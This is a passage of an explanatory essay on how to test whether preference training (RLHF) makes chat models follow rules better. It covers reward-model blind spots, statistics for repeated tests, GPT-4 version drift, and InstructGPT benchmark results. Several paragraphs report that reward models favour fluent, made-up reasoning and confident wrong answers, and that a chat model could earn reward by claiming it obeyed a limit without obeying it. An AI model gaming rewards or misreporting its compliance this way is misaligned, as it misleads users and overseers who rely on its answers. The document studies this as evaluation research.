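In RLHF, a rater's judgement affects the chat model only through the reward model. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings they weren't trained on with 70% accuracy, close to the rate at which two contractors agreed. But that figure is an average over many kinds of prompt, and nearly half of the prompts were requests for a piece of writing. A reward model could reach 70% by recognising good prose while missing most broken rules.

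*RewardBench 2* (2025) separates these abilities. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a reward model must pick one good answer out of four on most of the test's prompts, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One of the leading reward models averaged 78.4 across the test's six parts and scored 77.0 on mathematics, but only 50.0 on following instructions. A chat model trained on this reward model's scores would often get a higher score for breaking an instruction than for obeying it.

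Reward models' scores may also depend too little on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that deleting the problem statement hardly changed the scores that leading reward models gave to solutions, but altering the numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning changed them a lot. They concluded that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent.

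That is a serious weakness for altered puzzles. The goat-first plan is coherent and correctly solves the original puzzle. It is wrong here only because it breaks the rules in this question, so a reward model that largely ignores the question cannot detect the error. Solutions often restate the problem, which may partly explain the result, but a solver who has misread the rules will restate the wrong ones.

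*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found a similar preference for reasoning that reads well. It tested some of the highest-ranked reward models on answers in which the chat model had taken the solution from a hint in the prompt and then made up reasoning to justify it. The reward models tended to rate these answers above ones with genuine reasoning, because the made-up reasoning was often more fluent.

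Some developers use a language model to choose between two answers, and have it write out its reasons first. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons given by 19 such judges with those of human experts. In one example, a user wanted advertisements with a "count limit" of 100, which the expert took to mean 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer as the expert, but one reason it gave was that this answer described itself as "Under 100 Characters". It did not check whether the other answer was too long, whereas the larger o3 found that it broke the limit.

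Both judges would have scored full marks on a test that checked only their choice. But if o3-mini's judgements were used as the reward, a chat model could get a higher reward by saying it had obeyed a limit than by obeying it. Even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Wang and colleagues trained a judge by rewarding it for giving the right reasons as well as the right choice, which raised its match with human reasons from 25% to 37%.

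There is also evidence that a learned reward can locate a mistake. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that scores a solution token by token. On a school mathematics problem, it stayed positive through the valid steps and dropped sharply at the first wrong one. But this reward was learned from experts' worked solutions, not from people's choices between answers. It shows that a reward model can be sensitive to individual steps when its training data contain information about them, but choices between two whole answers mostly lack that information.

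### Rewarding answers that look right

Diogo Almeida, who co-authored the InstructGPT paper and worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4, used such weaknesses to criticise RLHF in general. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a write-up of his conference talk, he argued that reward models make wrong answers look right. A reward model can easily recognise and penalise an expression of doubt, but a confident error is harder to spot, so an unsure model gets a higher reward by sounding certain. Almeida has a commercial interest in this argument because his company, TypeSafe, has since released a model trained with a different method.

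Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) support part of his explanation in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached a high or low confidence score to identical answers and found that reward models consistently favoured the confident version, even when raters had rejected the answer. But their chat models generally became more accurate after RLHF as well as more overconfident, so a bias towards confidence need not cancel the benefits of training.

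If InstructGPT's researchers were right to blame their instructions to contractors for the model's hedging about the cannonball, ratings can also push a model towards too much doubt.

AI Engineer's write-up raises a broader objection, that preference training doesn't necessarily increase made-up facts. It cites Ouyang and colleagues' finding that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers on certain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is good evidence against the claim that RLHF always makes errors worse, but weaker evidence that ratings caused the improvement, because InstructGPT had also learned from written demonstrations and GPT-3 had not.

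The tasks also matter, because a rater can check the answers against a source. The model had to summarise a text or answer questions about it, in both cases using only information from the text. The lower error rate is therefore compatible with a narrower version of Almeida's view, in which ratings reduce errors that people can easily check but may reward those they can't.

### A right answer to build on

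Reweighting works only on answers the model might already give. If the old probability of a right answer is zero, no reward can raise it, because zero times any number is zero. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, used this to argue that RLHF can amplify reasoning already present in the starting model but cannot create new reasoning.

Taken literally, the condition excludes very little, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, though, a model trained by reinforcement learning must write a good answer before the reward can make that answer more likely. Suppose the model solves the lion puzzle once in a million attempts and raters prefer the right answer 90% of the time. In theory, training with β = 0.1 would make it right more than 99.9% of the time. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement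 learning stage. If all of them had been the lion puzzle and the model had answered each once, the chance of at least one right answer would have been about 3%.

GPT-4 probably had some correct reasoning for later training to strengthen, since it solved the lion puzzle once when letters replaced the animals and once after a hint. If a model never solves a puzzle, developers could provide such reasoning by adding a worked solution to the supervised training.

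### From one puzzle to the next

The formula for the best solution treats each prompt separately, so it does not imply that training on one puzzle will improve the answer to another. Any such improvement comes from the neural network using the same parameters for every prompt, which means a change made for one question can alter the answers to many others.

Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT had generalised the notion of following instructions. It could follow instructions to summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 needed more careful prompting for the same tasks. The researchers relied on informal probing rather than a measured success rate. InstructGPT's training again included demonstrations as well as ratings.

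Following an instruction in a new language is also a different kind of transfer from applying new rules. Ratings of the lion puzzle could teach a model to check which animals the rules keep apart, but they would equally reward a habit of taking the predator across first. Both approaches produce the same seven crossings, so a rater who looks only at the plan cannot distinguish them. The habit would fail on the original puzzle, where taking the wolf first leaves the goat alone with the cabbage.

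## What would count as success or failure on a repeated test?

The usual way to check whether training has removed a mistake is to ask a newer model an old question, as people have done since GPT-3. This test can be informative, but much less often than it seems. For example, asking the lion puzzle again would not show whether a model reads the rules or just takes the predator across first.

### Four claims about the same training

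Preference training could eliminate constraint violations, reduce them, leave them as common as before, or increase them. Suppose a finished chat model breaks a rule on 15% of its attempts at a set of altered puzzles. That rules out elimination, but choosing among the other three outcomes requires the model's error rate after SFT, just before preference training. If that rate was 40%, preference training reduced the errors. If it was 15%, the training left them as common as before, and if it was 5%, the training increased them.

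A success is just as hard to interpret. If the finished model never breaks a rule, the SFT model may never have broken one either, because of the base model or the demonstrations. Later RLVR could also have removed the errors. Without results from an earlier checkpoint, a success supports none of the four claims. Imnimo's report about GPT-4 likewise counts only against elimination, because Imnimo could not try the puzzle on GPT-4 as it was before human feedback.

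One genuine failure disproves the claim that errors never happen, but no number of successes can prove it. A tester therefore has to choose a threshold in advance, such as one failure in 100, and show that the error rate is below it.

Supporting the claim that training made no difference also takes many runs. Suppose two checkpoints each fail on 20% of 200 runs. The observed difference is zero, but the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about eight percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that range to two points either way takes about 3,100 runs per checkpoint.

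An average can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The June version corrected some of the March version's errors and made new ones.

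### How many runs are enough?

If a model solves the lion puzzle in all ten runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%. A model that failed 26% of the time would still pass all ten runs about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), and a higher failure rate would make that less likely. For n runs without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Result | True rates compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
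|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 runs | Failure rate up to 26% |
| 0 failures in 100 runs | Failure rate up to 3% |
| 0 failures in 299 runs | Failure rate up to 1% |
| 7 correct in 10 runs | Success rate from 35% to 93% |
| 70 correct in 100 runs | Success rate from 60% to 79% |

The rows for clean runs give one-sided bounds, which set only an upper limit on the model's failure rate. A two-sided interval, like those in the last two rows, would put the upper limit for ten clean runs at 31%.

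The textbook formula for error bars is unreliable on samples this small. It estimates the uncertainty as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of answers. This is zero when every answer is right, so ten successes out of ten would appear to prove that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, both of which give roughly 39% to 89% for seven correct out of ten. The table uses the exact method, which gives slightly wider intervals.

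Comparing two models takes more runs again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such a comparison. For a single prompt it reduces to:

runs per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of A + variance of B) / difference²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If one model fails 20% of the time and the other 10%, the variances are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the test needs about 196 runs per model. With only ten runs each, there is about a 38% chance that the better model would fail at least as often as the worse one.

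Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Lowering it makes repeated answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing so unless the low setting is what one wants to study. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time at its normal setting. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, so it scores 100% on that question, even though people using the normal setting get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

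### One prompt or many

Three hundred error-free runs of the lion puzzle would show that the model is reliable on that puzzle in that wording, but very little about how it would do on a puzzle with different forbidden pairs.

Miller splits the uncertainty in a test score into a part from the randomness of the answers and a part from the choice of questions. Repeating the questions reduces only the first part. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third. Asking each six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds.

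Twenty versions of one puzzle provide less evidence than twenty unrelated puzzles, because a model that can solve one version can probably solve the others. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for which questions shared a passage made the error bars three times as wide.

How failures are spread across puzzles also matters. Two models could each be right half the time, but one might always solve the same half of the puzzles and never the rest, while the other has an even chance on each. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency score that averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first model scores 1 and the second scores 0.

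Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness separately by comparing accuracy on reworded prompts with accuracy on the originals. Rewording a puzzle doesn't change the right answer, so a model could solve any number of reworded lion puzzles and still fail when the rules, and therefore the answer, change.

People also mean different things when they say that a model "can" solve a puzzle. One meaning is that it succeeds at least once in k attempts, which researchers write as pass@k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimates are:

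pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark averages both estimates over all its tasks. If a model succeeds in seven of ten attempts, pass@3 is 99% and pass^3 is 29%.

The share of tasks a model completes at least once can be far higher than the share it completes every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking within a company's policy, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of attempts. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.93% of them all 20 times.

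Many of Qwen's successes and failures were consistent across attempts, which its average success rate does not show. It completed more than a tenth of the tasks on all 20 attempts and failed another tenth every time. If every task had been equally hard for Qwen, its chance of completing any given task 20 times in a row would have been about two in a million. Claude Opus 5's results were even more consistent. It succeeded on 66.50% of attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks every time.

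Whether preference training appears to work can depend on the measure. In the earlier worked example, training raised a model's success rate on the lion puzzle from 30% to 79%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts was already 97% before training, so a test of whether the model can ever solve the puzzle would show almost no change. The chance of ten successes in a row rose from about six in a million to 9%, which is a large improvement in reliability but still far from eliminating the error.

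### A fair comparison

The test needs a pair of matched checkpoints, one from just before preference training and one from just after, and both must answer the same questions. Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because both models tend to do worse on the same ones. In one of Miller's examples, comparing the models question by question cuts the variance by a third.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used a similar design to study forecasting. It compared the base and chat versions of two Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, on freshly generated series of numbers. One hundred series simulated epidemics that grow fast and then collapse, and another hundred grew steadily as a control. On the longest epidemic forecasts, later training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the series for the smaller model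 and 63% for the larger one. It had no such effect on the control series.

The control shows that the chat models had not simply become worse at forecasting in general. But the comparison cannot show that human preferences caused the damage because, as Merrill and colleagues note, turning a base model into a chat model involves other training as well as RLHF. Separating their effects requires testing a checkpoint from after each stage.

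The test should also use prompts that suit the base model. It continues text, so it may answer a bare question poorly even when it could have solved the problem. In *My Bet*, Alexander gave the newer GPT-3 a sentence about leaving keys in a pub and going home, which ended with "My keys are now". The model's continuation said they were in a purse. When he rewrote the problem as a question with a space for the answer, the model correctly said they were in the bar. Testers who use only the first wording on a base model may conclude that preference training taught it to reason, when the training only taught it to recognise a question.

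Alexander's rewording was not a fair test either, since he reworded only questions that the model had failed, which can raise a score but never lower it. A better procedure is to try the same number of wordings on every checkpoint and report them all.

Choosing only questions that an older model failed, which was Davis's objection to Alexander's test, has a similar effect. If a model is right half the time on every question and a tester repeats six questions it failed, it will get about three right without having changed. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) report re-running all 80 or so prompts. Successes rose from 45% of tests in 2020 to 50% in 2022, a difference that chance could easily produce. In one new failure, the 2022 version answered five to a problem about frogs on a log (six minus two plus three), which the 2020 version had correctly answered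 as seven.

The test should include both the original questions and new variants that no model has trained on. Without the original wolf puzzle, for example, a tester could mistake the predator-first habit for an ability.

Testers also have to check that each puzzle has a solution. This is easy for the lion puzzle, because the traveller, lion, goat and cabbage can each be on one of two banks, which gives a program only 16 arrangements to search. Larger puzzles need checking too. Critics of a 2025 river-crossing experiment pointed out that some of its puzzles were impossible. Testers can use impossible questions on purpose if they decide beforehand what a good answer would be. Davis and Marcus gave GPT-3 a prompt describing a photograph of Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 dated the photograph to no earlier than 1928, which they marked as a failure.

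The scoring rule needs to be written down before anyone sees the answers. In April 2023 the blog post *no worries yet* reported four attempts by ChatGPT at a puzzle about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. B says that A admitted to being a knave, and C says B is lying. Neither a knight nor a knave could admit to being a knave, so B is lying and C is a knight. ChatGPT called C a knight in two of its four answers, but its reasoning was faulty both times. Its score is 50% if only the conclusion counts and zero if the reasoning must also be valid. Four attempts are also too few to estimate either rate, because two successes in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

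Following instructions and solving the problem also need separate scores. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write Python programs and return only the code. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its programs. With the extra text removed, the June version passed on 70% of the problems, against 52% for March, so its programming had improved even though it followed the instruction less well.

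Finally, people should answer the same questions under similar conditions. BoiledCabbage's near miss with the lion puzzle suggests that some people would fail it on a quick reading. A human baseline matters most when a question leaves a requirement unstated, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, because what seems obvious to the tester may not be obvious to other people.

### Models that change between tests

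Companies can update a chat model without changing its name, so two tests of "GPT-4" may be tests of different models. Chen and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in July 2023. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had kept available as dated snapshots. Their most striking result concerned prime numbers.

The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of them in March and 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become stupid, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money.

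In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied by testing GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime too, while the June version called almost every number composite. On their account, neither version checked for factors. The March version listed possible divisors, then gave an answer without doing the divisions. The models' usual guess had changed from prime to composite, and accuracy collapsed because the original test contained only primes.

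Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers, so it got about half of them right.

These results seem to contradict the reply, because a March version that called everything prime would also have scored about 50%. The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Only about one composite in twenty within their range passes that filter. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which are easy to spot because they are even or end in five. The March version could apparently recognise the easy ones and mostly guessed on the rest. The June version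 did not show this skill, which falls well short of testing whether a number is prime.

The June version may not have lost the skill. The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step, but the June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, and the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage had come from following the instruction.

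Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which they say a model acquires in its original training, from behaviour, which fine-tuning changes easily and often. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. The distinction is useful, but it can make the change sound more harmless than it was. If a user asks for reasoning and gets only "No", the answer violates the instruction, even if the model could have followed it with another prompt.

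Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 followed plain instructions. It put its answer in square brackets in the requested form 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. In their example of a June failure, GPT-4 used the brackets but capitalised the answer, so a more lenient scoring rule would have produced a much smaller drop. Strict scoring is a less likely explanation for the other declines. When asked not to apologise or describe itself as an AI model, GPT-4 complied on 74% of prompts in March and 19% in June. Its performance on three simple formatting instructions changed by no more than four points, but it fell by 24 points when two of them, adding commas and removing quotation marks, were combined.

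None of this shows what preference training did, because an OpenAI update could also have included new demonstrations, new ratings or changes to safety training. The researchers called the updates opaque. James Zou, one of the three researchers, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

In their study, the researchers gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, a control that every repeated test should copy. The March version's answers differed between its two runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, which is more than randomness alone can explain.

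*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), a more recent project, lacks that control. It gave 16 models about a hundred everyday tasks on a regular schedule, daily for most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. The researchers took such reversals as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. But the two models averaged 73% and 72%, and each had a single attempt at each task per run. Models with such close averages will often trade places by chance. The July trial run provides better evidence of change after release, because GPT-5.6 Sol's results appeared to worsen within days and OpenAI then reported a change to the model.

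It is safest to test models whose weights anyone can download and keep. For models available only through a company's service, testers can use dated snapshots, save every answer, and run the old and new versions on the same day. In 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, which limited how long testers could run such comparisons.

### Companies that train on known failures

Once a failure becomes well known, developers may train on it. If a newer model then answers correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has learned to reason or only learned that answer.

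In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith thought he had caught OpenAI doing something of this kind. The statistician Andrew Gelman reported the accusation in a blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022). In January, Smith had asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 gave contradictory answers, and in one of them asked whether he had a TV. When he asked twice more on 18 March, it advised against it both times.

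Smith then noticed that some of GPT-3's answers had changed overnight. On 18 March, it responded that there was no definitive answer to whether he should use random numbers to grade his students. On 19 March, it responded that he should not. The same thing happened when he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. He had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to label data, and concluded that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand.

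The contractors were not editing generated answers. They had produced training data for InstructGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues openly described. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company did not hire people to edit answers. Smith accepted that he was mistaken, and Gelman changed his headline and added a correction.

A commenter on Gelman's post offered a simpler explanation for the overnight changes, which is that the model's answers vary from one try to the next. The commenter asked the campfire question several times in a row and got different answers, including one that recommended either a match or a bat. Smith had published five questions that got an evasive answer one day and a direct answer the next. If an unchanged model gave direct answers 75% of the time, five such questions would all get direct answers on a second try about 24% of the time.

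Randomness is a weaker explanation for why the answers changed from absurd to sensible and nearly identical between January and March. Gelman thought OpenAI might have updated the model without announcing it. A commenter on *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a LessWrong post about the affair, pointed out that InstructGPT was a separate model from the original GPT-3. If Smith's later questions went to InstructGPT, he may have seen an effect of training on human data and mistaken it for people typing the answers.

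The general worry is reasonable, although the accusation was wrong. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year, it asked users to report bad answers, offered up to $500 in credits through a feedback contest, and promised regular updates. Ouyang and colleagues had already proposed searching for prompts that make a model fail and adding them to the training data. A developer who does this is using preference training as intended, but it would be a mistake to treat the model's success on those prompts as evidence about how it handles others.

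The natural way to check whether a model has learned only the publicised puzzles is to test it on new variants of them. Alexander paired each of Marcus's GPT-2 questions with a similar one of his own, and found no sign that OpenAI had added the published answers by hand. The check works best when a checkpoint from before preference training takes the same test. Suppose a model's success rate rises during preference training from 20% to 95% on publicised puzzles, but only from 20% to 30% on equally hard new ones. Preference training then improved rule-following by perhaps ten percentage points, and the rest of the gain was specific to puzzles the model had seen.

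Keeping a test secret helps, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues don't publish theirs. But anyone who tests a model through a company's service sends the company the questions, if not the answers. Writing new variants for each round helps protect the test even if the company has the earlier questions. Chen and colleagues did something similar for programming, using 50 recent problems whose first public solutions appeared in December 2022.

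### Four explanations for a failure

Even a well-measured failure can have several causes. The model may be unable to find a valid plan. It may be able to find one, but reproduce a memorised solution when the wording is familiar. Preference training may have taught it a habit that interferes, such as answering without working through the rules. Or the question may be flawed, because it has no solution or more than one reasonable reading.

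Replacing the animals with letters, as gniv did, distinguishes a missing ability from a memorised solution, but one success with letters shows only that the model has the ability. Showing that it lacks the ability is harder, because even after 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%.

The causes can also combine. Raters who like fluent, familiar plans could reinforce a solution that the base model had memorised, so the error would exist before preference training and become more common after it. The controls therefore work best when run together on the same set of puzzles.

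| Explanation | Control | Result that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Replace the familiar names with letters and run the puzzle hundreds of times at each checkpoint | The model almost never succeeds at any checkpoint, although people and a search program find the solution |
| Memorised solution taking over | Compare familiar names with letters, keeping the rules the same | The model succeeds with letters but gives the well-known plan with the names, even before preference training |
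| Learned habit | Compare the checkpoints just before and just after preference training, on puzzles and on unrelated prompts | The error is rare before and common after, and a similar error appears on the unrelated prompts |
| Faulty question | Search for a solution by program and give the question to people | No solution exists, or people disagree about what the question asks, and the failure disappears once the question is corrected |

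## What changes when a model is tested before and after preference training?

A fair test of preference training needs a checkpoint from just before that training. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI came close to this in 2022, when they compared four versions of GPT-3 at each of three sizes: the base model, an SFT model, a model further trained with reinforcement learning on human ratings, and InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning also included some ordinary text prediction. These models are long obsolete, but few later experiments separated the stages as clearly.

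Reinforcement learning started from a slightly different model than the SFT model. The SFT model had gone through the contractors' example answers 16 times, while the starting model had gone through them only twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The researchers found that the choice of starting model made little difference, so comparing the SFT model with the later ones gives a reasonable estimate of the ratings' effect.

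### Did InstructGPT obey more constraints?

Contractors marked whether each answer satisfied the constraint in the instruction. InstructGPT's answers satisfied it more often than GPT-3's, and more often attempted the right task. Ouyang and colleagues published the rates as charts. The main chart averages over the three model sizes and its scale stops at 50%, so even the best version probably left many constraints unmet. But the rates would also be low if contractors marked "no" for prompts without a constraint.

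GPT-3 and InstructGPT came in the same sizes, so greater size can't explain the improvement. Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. But InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and ratings, so comparing it with GPT-3 can't separate their effects.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model about 73% of the time, so training on human ratings added something that training on demonstrations had not. But this is a weak test of rule-following, because the contractors judged each answer as a whole.

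Training on human ratings may have made the models worse at using only the information in a given text. InstructGPT violated this requirement about half as often as GPT-3, but Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) point out in *Would I Lie To You?* that the RLHF models made up information more often than the model trained on demonstrations alone. If so, the demonstrations produced the whole improvement, and the ratings then reversed part of it.

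### What InstructGPT lost and regained

Ouyang and colleagues also ran every version on public benchmarks. The table gives the largest models' scores when the prompt included solved examples, which makes the comparison fairer to GPT-3.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning on ratings | InstructGPT | Change from SFT, ratings only | Change from SFT, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
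| RTE (does a conclusion follow from a passage?) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 | +1.1 | +6.5 |
| WSC (which noun does a pronoun refer to?) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| HellaSwag (which ending makes sense?) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | +1.8 | +7.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | −8.1 | −2.5 |
| SQuAD 2 (questions about a text) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | −14.0 | +4.0 |
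| QuAC (a series of questions about a text) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 | −12.8 | −1.8 |

The first three scores are percentages of correct answers. The others measure how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

RTE is the closest of the six to a test for invalid inference. In one question, a passage states that a magnetic train system is technically ready for commercial use, and the model must decide whether it follows that the system is in commercial use. With solved examples in the prompt, training on ratings added 1.1 points, about three questions out of 277. Without them, it raised the score from 57.0 to 70.4. The SFT model could already score 70 with a few examples, so the training seems mostly to have made the examples unnecessary. That helps users, who rarely supply examples, but it doesn't show that the model got better at working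 out what follows from a passage.

The large losses are harder to interpret. SQuAD 2 includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and the prompt told the model to reply "Not in background" to those. A model that answered anyway would break that instruction. But a correct answer with extra words would also lose points, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. This explanation doesn't account for the loss on WSC, where the rated model got 13 fewer questions right out of 104.

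Training on preference ratings lowered DROP scores by 2.2 points for the smallest model, 3.9 for the middle one and 8.1 for the largest. In this case, at least, using a larger model did not reduce the side effects of preference training.

The researchers called such losses an "alignment tax" and tested two remedies. One was a stronger KL penalty, which they raised to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model. The reward fell significantly, yet the benchmark scores never fully recovered, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts. Those prompts were mostly requests from OpenAI's customers, so the penalty does little to preserve skills that they don't require.

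Training the model to also predict some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning worked better. It reduced the losses without making contractors like the model's answers less. The resulting model, InstructGPT, beat the SFT model on four of the six tests in the table, but the extra text prediction contributed to these gains, so they don't measure the effect of ratings alone.

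Training on ratings appears to have had its largest effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. An automatic judge counted 27% of the largest SFT model's answers as both true and informative, compared with 75% after training on ratings. When people judged the answers, the researchers described the improvement over GPT-3 as "small but significant", so the automatic scores probably exaggerate the gain. Avoiding a popular myth is also a different skill from keeping to a puzzle's rules.

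### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability in exams came mainly from its original training.

Scores on individual exams changed more than the average score did. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and the typical change was 5.5 percentage points.

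| Exam | Base model | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |
| Average of all 28 exams | 73.7% | 74.0% | +0.3 |

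The exams were too short to show that RLHF improved some kinds of reasoning and damaged others. The GRE scores correspond to 23 and 27 right answers out of 40, and the AMC 12 scores to five and eight out of 25. If a fifth of GPT-4's answers changed between the two versions, and each change was as likely to correct an error as to introduce one, the score on a 50-question exam would move by about five percentage points on average, close to what OpenAI found. The changes also follow no consistent pattern by subject, since mathematics scores rose on the GRE and AMC 12 but fell on the SAT, AMC 10 and AP Calculus.

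The LSAT is the most relevant exam because at the time it included logic puzzles with explicit rules, such as who may sit next to whom. A five-point gain would be worthwhile, but it could easily be luck on a single exam of about 100 questions. The puzzles also made up only part of the exam.

This comparison holds model size constant, unlike the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. It was also reasonably fair to the base model, because the prompt was written as an answer key with worked examples for the model to continue. But besides training the later version on human ratings, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to score some answers against written rules and added demonstrations aimed at particular weaknesses. The near-equal averages therefore reflect the combined effect of the whole process, in which a gain from one part could have offset a loss from another.

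Multiple choice also leaves out most of what matters for constraint violations. GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing, but only the letter counted towards the score. An explanation could contradict itself and still end with the right letter, as ChatGPT's did twice on the puzzle about knights and knaves. The exam's four options also help the model in a way that a chat does not. A model that would have proposed a forbidden move may avoid it when choosing from four plans, and it will pick the right one a quarter of the time by guessing.

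OpenAI didn't compare written answers before and after RLHF because the finished model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage. Leaving them out is sensible in a test of knowledge, but it excludes the improvement that preference training was supposed to bring. The results are good evidence that RLHF did not raise GPT-4's general exam ability much, but almost no evidence about whether it made the model break fewer rules in its own writing. OpenAI acknowledged that the finished GPT-4 still made simple reasoning errors, accepted obviously false statements from users, and failed to double-check its work when it was likely to be wrong.

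### Less reliable confidence

GPT-4's base model was well calibrated, but later training made its calibration significantly worse. OpenAI tested this by measuring the probability that each version gave to its chosen answer on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The decline fits Raza Habib's remark about fine-tuning on preferences.

If preference training makes popular answers much more likely but no more correct, as in the worked example with a weak KL penalty, we would expect the model to lose calibration. OpenAI didn't establish that this caused GPT-4's loss of calibration.

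With the base model, a developer could treat a low-probability answer as a possible error and ask for a second attempt or a human check. Low probability is a less dependable warning after preference training, so errors can become harder to detect even if accuracy stays level.

### Trick questions that stopped working

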